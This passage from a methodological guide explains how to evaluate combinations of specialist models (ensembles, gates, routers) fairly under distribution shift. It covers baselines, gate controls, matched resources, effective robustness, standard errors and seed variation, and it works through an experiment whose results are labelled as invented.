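Choosing the best member in hindsight is even more unfair when the test covers several shifts, because the evaluator can choose a different member for each. If the night member scores best on night photos and the fog member on foggy ones, combining their scores gives the performance of a router that always knows the domain, which no single member could match. The best member can also depend on arbitrary scoring choices, as it did in Lee's experiment.

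The experimenter should use validation data to choose the combination's best single model, and name it before the test. If users could realistically label a few photos from the new domain, the experimenter may use those photos both to choose the single model and to set the combination's weights.

The hindsight winner's score is still worth reporting if it is clearly labelled. Beating it is a harder test, and a combination that fails may still be better than any member a user could have chosen. Reporting the best of ten combinations introduces the same bias, but in the combination's favour. The bias also arises when choosing among several versions of a comparator, such as votes among 4, 8 or 16 samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests choosing the version on one part of the test data and scoring it on the rest, or fitting a curve to the scores of all the versions, constrained never to fall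 as the budget rises.

### Step 3: Add controls for the gate

A gated combination can fail because the gate chooses badly or because the specialists aren't good enough. To tell these faults apart, an experimenter can keep the members fixed and replace only the gate. Here are invented results for day, night and fog photos from new places:

| Rule for combining the members | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice of one member | 61% |
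| Equal weights | 68% |
| Learned gate | 72% |
| Specialist chosen by the true domain label | 80% |
| Oracle gate | 91% |

The learned gate is four points better than equal weights, so it helps. It is eight points worse than choosing by the true label, so recognising the conditions more reliably could improve the system a good deal. If the true labels had produced only 73%, better recognition would gain little, and the experimenter should work on the specialists instead. The 11 points between the true labels and the oracle gate are harder to interpret, because the oracle gate's score also counts answers that a specialist got right by luck.

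A learned gate can do better than routing by the true labels if it detects useful differences within a domain or blends several members. Torti and colleagues checked for this on familiar kinds of prompt by comparing nearest-neighbour routing with a table that listed the best model for each family or topic. They looked at the prompts where the two methods gave different models. The router's average gain over the table was small.

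For a router, the best random control shuffles the router's actual decisions among the inputs. If the router sent 70% of inputs to a cheap model and 30% to an expensive one, the shuffled version does the same, so it costs about the same. Any advantage of the real router must then come from matching inputs to models.

A fair control for the learned gate in a mixture of experts requires training a second mixture with a fixed random gate from the start. Replacing the gate after training is not a fair control, because the experts have adapted to the gate they trained with.

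The true-label control isn't available for a domain that no specialist covers, since no label is right. The comparison with equal weights is then the most informative. If the learned gate scores lower on snow photos than equal weights do, it is probably giving too much weight to an unsuitable member.

### Step 4: Declare the matched resources

The main resources are total parameters, active parameters (those a model uses on each input), training operations, test operations, data and tuning trials. No comparison can match all of them. For example, if a router picks one of three networks for each input, and each network has 100 million parameters, the system has 300 million total parameters but 100 million active ones, not counting the router. A single model that uses all its parameters on every input can match only one of those two figures.

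| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters per photo |
|---|---|---|
| Router over three networks | 300 million | 100 million |
| Small dense network | 100 million | 100 million |
| Large dense network | 300 million | 300 million |

A dense network uses all its parameters on every photo, so no single dense network can match both the router's active parameters and its total. The experimenter therefore needs a small dense network that matches the active parameters and a large one that matches the total. If the router beats only the small network, it is more accurate for about the same number of operations, but its greater total size may be the reason. If it also beats the large network, size can't explain the gain. If the small network does as well as the router, the router has no advantage for its compute or its size, because the small network uses about the same number of operations and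 has fewer parameters.

Training involves a similar conflict. Suppose the pool contains 300,000 photos, 100,000 for each specialist. If every network trains on its data once, the three specialists process 300,000 photos in total, while three generalists, each using the whole pool, process 900,000. Each specialist could train on its photos three times to equalise the training operations, but then only the specialists would train on repeated data. The choice can decide the result, as it did for one pair of language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested.

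Tuning trials are easy to overlook. If the experimenter tries 20 settings for each of three specialists and 20 for the gate, the larger network should get 80 trials. Each of its trials uses more compute, however, so matching the number of trials doesn't equalize tuning compute.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends declaring which resources are matched before looking at the results, and reporting whether the experiment controlled, roughly matched, only measured or ignored each resource. Conclusions apply only to the declared resources. For example, a finding that combined models do better at equal test operations is useful to someone who pays for every query, but less useful to someone whose device can't store three networks.

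### Step 5: Choose the shifts and leave them alone

The test should include at least one shift that a specialist covers and one that no specialist covers. For the animal classifiers, these could be foggy photos from new places and photos taken in snow. The foggy photos test whether a specialist's skill carries over to new scenes. The snow photos test whether the combination can handle a condition that its makers didn't prepare for, which is what most people mean by robustness.

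Scores from these photos must not influence any design choice, including the gate's settings, the members' weights, the number of experts and when training stops. Small leaks are easy to miss. Torti and colleagues selected their routers' settings on training data only, but they chose which layer of the language model to read after exploring RouterBench, one of their two test benchmarks. The other, SPROUT, is therefore a cleaner test of that choice. The nearest-neighbour router gained less on SPROUT than on RouterBench, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Torti and colleagues also checked other layers and report that the result was robust.

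Choosing the benchmark after seeing results can decide the winner. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* reports that the ranking of two open-source routers, Aurelio Semantic Router and LiteLLM Router, depends on whether they are compared on RouterBench or on BFCL, which tests the use of software tools. Likewise, Torti and colleagues found that their best router beat SharedTrunkNet on RouterBench (0.7157 to 0.6949) but lost to it on SPROUT (0.7767 to 0.7829).

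An experimenter can prove that the test items did not change by publishing a hash of the list, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered an item. Lee did this for the test questions and also fixed the rules for combining scores before running the models. Readers can't check the hash until the list is public, but the experimenter can no longer quietly replace questions.

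The test should also specify how to average results across conditions. Suppose a test has 9,000 foggy photos and 1,000 snow photos, and the combination gains two points in fog but loses five in snow. If every photo counts equally, it gains 1.3 points on average. If both conditions count equally, it loses 1.5. Torti and colleagues report both kinds of average for their families of tasks. It is safest to publish the result for each shift as well.

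It is harder to find a shift that is new to the specialists if they are pre-trained. A network trained on web pictures has probably seen animals in snow, even if the photos later used to train the specialists contained none. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* raises this problem for standard image tests, which may no longer be new to models trained on very large collections. If the experimenter can't inspect the pre-training data, the generalists and the larger network should at least use the same pre-trained weights or pre-training data as the specialists.

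### Step 6: Measure raw gain and effective robustness

The experimenter should report both the raw gain in shifted accuracy and effective robustness, since either can mislead on its own. The usual calculation of effective robustness is unreliable when models have different training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* shows this by testing models trained on ImageNet and models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models generally seemed more robust when ImageNet accuracy was the in-distribution score, but the ImageNet models mostly did when accuracy on YFCC photos was used instead. A model tends to score poorly on a test set that doesn't match its training data, so the trend line predicts a low shifted accuracy for it, which is easy to exceed.

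The 2023 proposal is to use one in-distribution test set for each source of training data. With two sources, the prediction becomes

predicted shifted accuracy = expit(w₁ logit(a₁) + w₂ logit(a₂) + b)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the model's accuracies on the two test sets, expit is the inverse of the logit, and the experimenter fits w₁, w₂ and b to many single models. The prediction now comes from a plane instead of a line.

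For example, suppose a daylight network scores 90% on day photos and 60% on night photos, while a combination of a day specialist and a night specialist scores 90% and 88%. If the fitted values are w₁ = 0.5 for day, w₂ = 0.4 for night and b = −0.3, the formula predicts 72% on snow photos for the daylight network and 83% for the combination. If the combination scores 83%, it has no effective robustness. A line fitted to networks like the daylight one using only day accuracy would have predicted 72% for both, making the combination appear to have 11 points of effective robustness.

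In the experiments, the correction reduced the average effective robustness of models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned pictures, from 6.0 points to zero. On ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in shifted accuracy among models trained on ImageNet, LAION or both, while the two accuracies together explained 98%.

Fitting the plane takes many models. The comparison of ImageNet with YFCC used 103, some trained on one source and some on mixtures in different proportions. Three specialists with three sources would probably need more. The experimenter must also know what every model trained on, and the in-distribution test sets must resemble one another more than they resemble the shifted data. It is unclear how to apply the method to some combinations. Models made by averaging LAION-trained weights with fine-tuned ones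 kept an average effective robustness of 4.7 points, but the paper draws no firm conclusion because it is uncertain what counts as an averaged model's training distribution.

If the experimenter trains all the models, a simpler option is to draw the training photos for the combined specialists, the combined generalists and the larger network from the same pool. A test set drawn from that pool then gives each of them a suitable in-distribution score. The single models that define the trend line should also be trained on photos from this pool. Otherwise, a combination may rise above the line only because its members were trained on more data, a pattern seen in the tests by Taori and colleagues.

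### Telling a gain from chance

Suppose the combination scores one point higher than the larger network on the same photos, and the two differ in correctness on 6% of the photos. The combination alone is then right on 3.5% of them, and the larger network alone on 2.5%. Score each photo +1 if only the combination is right, −1 if only the larger network is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the gain of 0.01, and the variance is 0.06 − 0.01², or 0.0599. With N independent photos,

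standard error of the gain = √(0.0599 / N)

With 10,000 photos, the standard error is 0.24 points, so a one-point gain is about four standard errors and almost certainly not due to luck in the choice of photos. With 500 photos, the standard error is 1.1 points, so the same gain is less than one standard error. The experimenter would need about 4,700 photos for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain at the usual 5% significance level.

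Testing both models on the same photos makes the comparison more sensitive, because hard photos lower both scores. If the two models scored 80% and 81% on separate sets of 10,000 photos, the standard error of the difference would be 0.56 points, so the 1-point gain would be only 1.8 standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommend paired comparisons for language models.

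For language models, averaging the scores of repeated answers to each question reduces the noise further. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers the required gap to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

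The formula assumes that the photos are independent. If the 10,000 photos come from 20 cameras, a model that does poorly with one camera's background may fail on hundreds of them. For equal groups of m photos, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores of photos from the same camera. With 500 photos per camera, even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies the standard error by about 2.4, and the gain drops from four standard errors to fewer than two. A common remedy is to estimate the error by resampling whole cameras rather than single photos. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly resamples whole questions rather than individual rewordings.

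It also cites Messing (2026), who found that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of a particular test, an apparent gain of four standard errors would actually be 1.6 to 2.4 standard errors.

### Variation between training seeds

To claim that one method is better than another, and not just that one trained network is better than another, the experimenter has to train networks with each method several times, using different random seeds. A larger test set can't remove the luck in training, because a network that happened to get a good seed will do better across thousands of photos.

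Suppose that retraining both models changes the gain with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With 10,000 photos and one training run of each, the total standard error is

√(0.24² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.84 points

so a one-point gain is only 1.2 standard errors. A million photos would barely help. Five runs of each method reduce the training part to 0.8/√5, or 0.36 points, and the total to about 0.43. The gain is then 2.3 standard errors, although an estimate of seed variation from five runs is itself rough.

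The effect of training seeds varies between tests. Wang compared language models that differed only in their training seeds, using error estimates based on the questions, and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one benchmark and fewer on another. The experimenter therefore has to measure seed variation for the test being used.

Each repetition should use a freshly trained combination. For each architecture, Abe and colleagues instead drew all their ensembles from the same few trained copies. This saves a lot of training, but any two ensembles share three of their four members, so their scores will usually vary less than those of ensembles trained separately.

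A null test can check the whole procedure. The experimenter trains two generalist ensembles by the same method with different seeds, then compares them as if one were the new combination. If the analysis often shows a significant gain despite there being no true effect, its error estimates are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model.

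### A worked two-by-two experiment

The central experiment varies whether the networks are specialists or generalists and whether they work alone or together. Suppose an experimenter has equal numbers of day, night and fog photos. Three specialists each train on a different kind, and three generalists each train on all three kinds. All six networks have the same architecture and the same number of training steps. Each group of three gets a gate trained on the same validation photos, so that the gate doesn't give either group an advantage. The experimenter also trains and tunes one larger network with as many parameters as the three networks in a group combined.

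The test covers conditions seen in training but at new sites, as well as snow, which appears in none of the training photos. The invented scores below are averages over five training runs. Each difference between the combined models and the larger network has a standard error of 0.4 points.

| Model | New sites, known conditions | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist, on average | 70% | 60% |
| One generalist, on average | 78% | 69% |
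| Three specialists together | 84% | 73% |
| Three generalists together | 81% | 74% |
| One larger network | 82% | 75% |

Combining the specialists raises their accuracy by 14 points at the new sites and 13 points in snow, compared with 3 and 5 points for the generalists. The specialists gain more partly because each is weak alone, and in snow the combined specialists still do worse than the combined generalists. Comparing only the gains could therefore lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that specialists are better in both tests.

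Comparing the two combinations shows the effect of specialisation. At the new sites, the combined specialists lead the combined generalists by three points and the larger network by two. In snow, they trail the combined generalists by one point and the larger network by two. Each difference is at least 2.5 standard errors, so each is unlikely to be due to chance.

To test for effective robustness, the experimenter then compares the combined specialists' scores with the trend line for single networks trained on the same pool. Suppose the combined specialists score 92% on new day, night and fog photos from the original sites. For a single network with that score, the line predicts 82% at the new sites and 75% in snow. If the combined specialists score 84% and 73%, their effective robustness is two points at the new sites and minus two in snow. The table shows how to interpret this pattern and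 others.

| Result for the combined specialists | What it supports |
|---|---|
| They beat their average member but not the best member chosen on validation data | Only the weakest claim, and a user could run one specialist instead |
| They beat every specialist but only match the combined generalists | Combining helps, but specialisation adds nothing |
| They beat the combined generalists but not the larger network | Specialisation improves the ensemble, but one model of the same size does as well |
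| They beat both but lie on the trend line | The combination is a better use of the matched resources, with no effective robustness |
| They beat both and lie above the trend line | The combination is better at the matched resources and has effective robustness |
| They beat both only with true domain labels | The specialists are useful, but the gate is not good enough |
| They beat both under known conditions but not in snow | Specialisation helps with conditions the specialists cover, but not with the new one |

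The invented results fit the last row. To find out why the specialists do worse in snow, the experimenter could replace their gate with equal weights. If that raised their score from 73% to 76%, the gate would be the problem. If the score didn't rise, the next step would be to check how often at least one specialist recognises the animals in snow.
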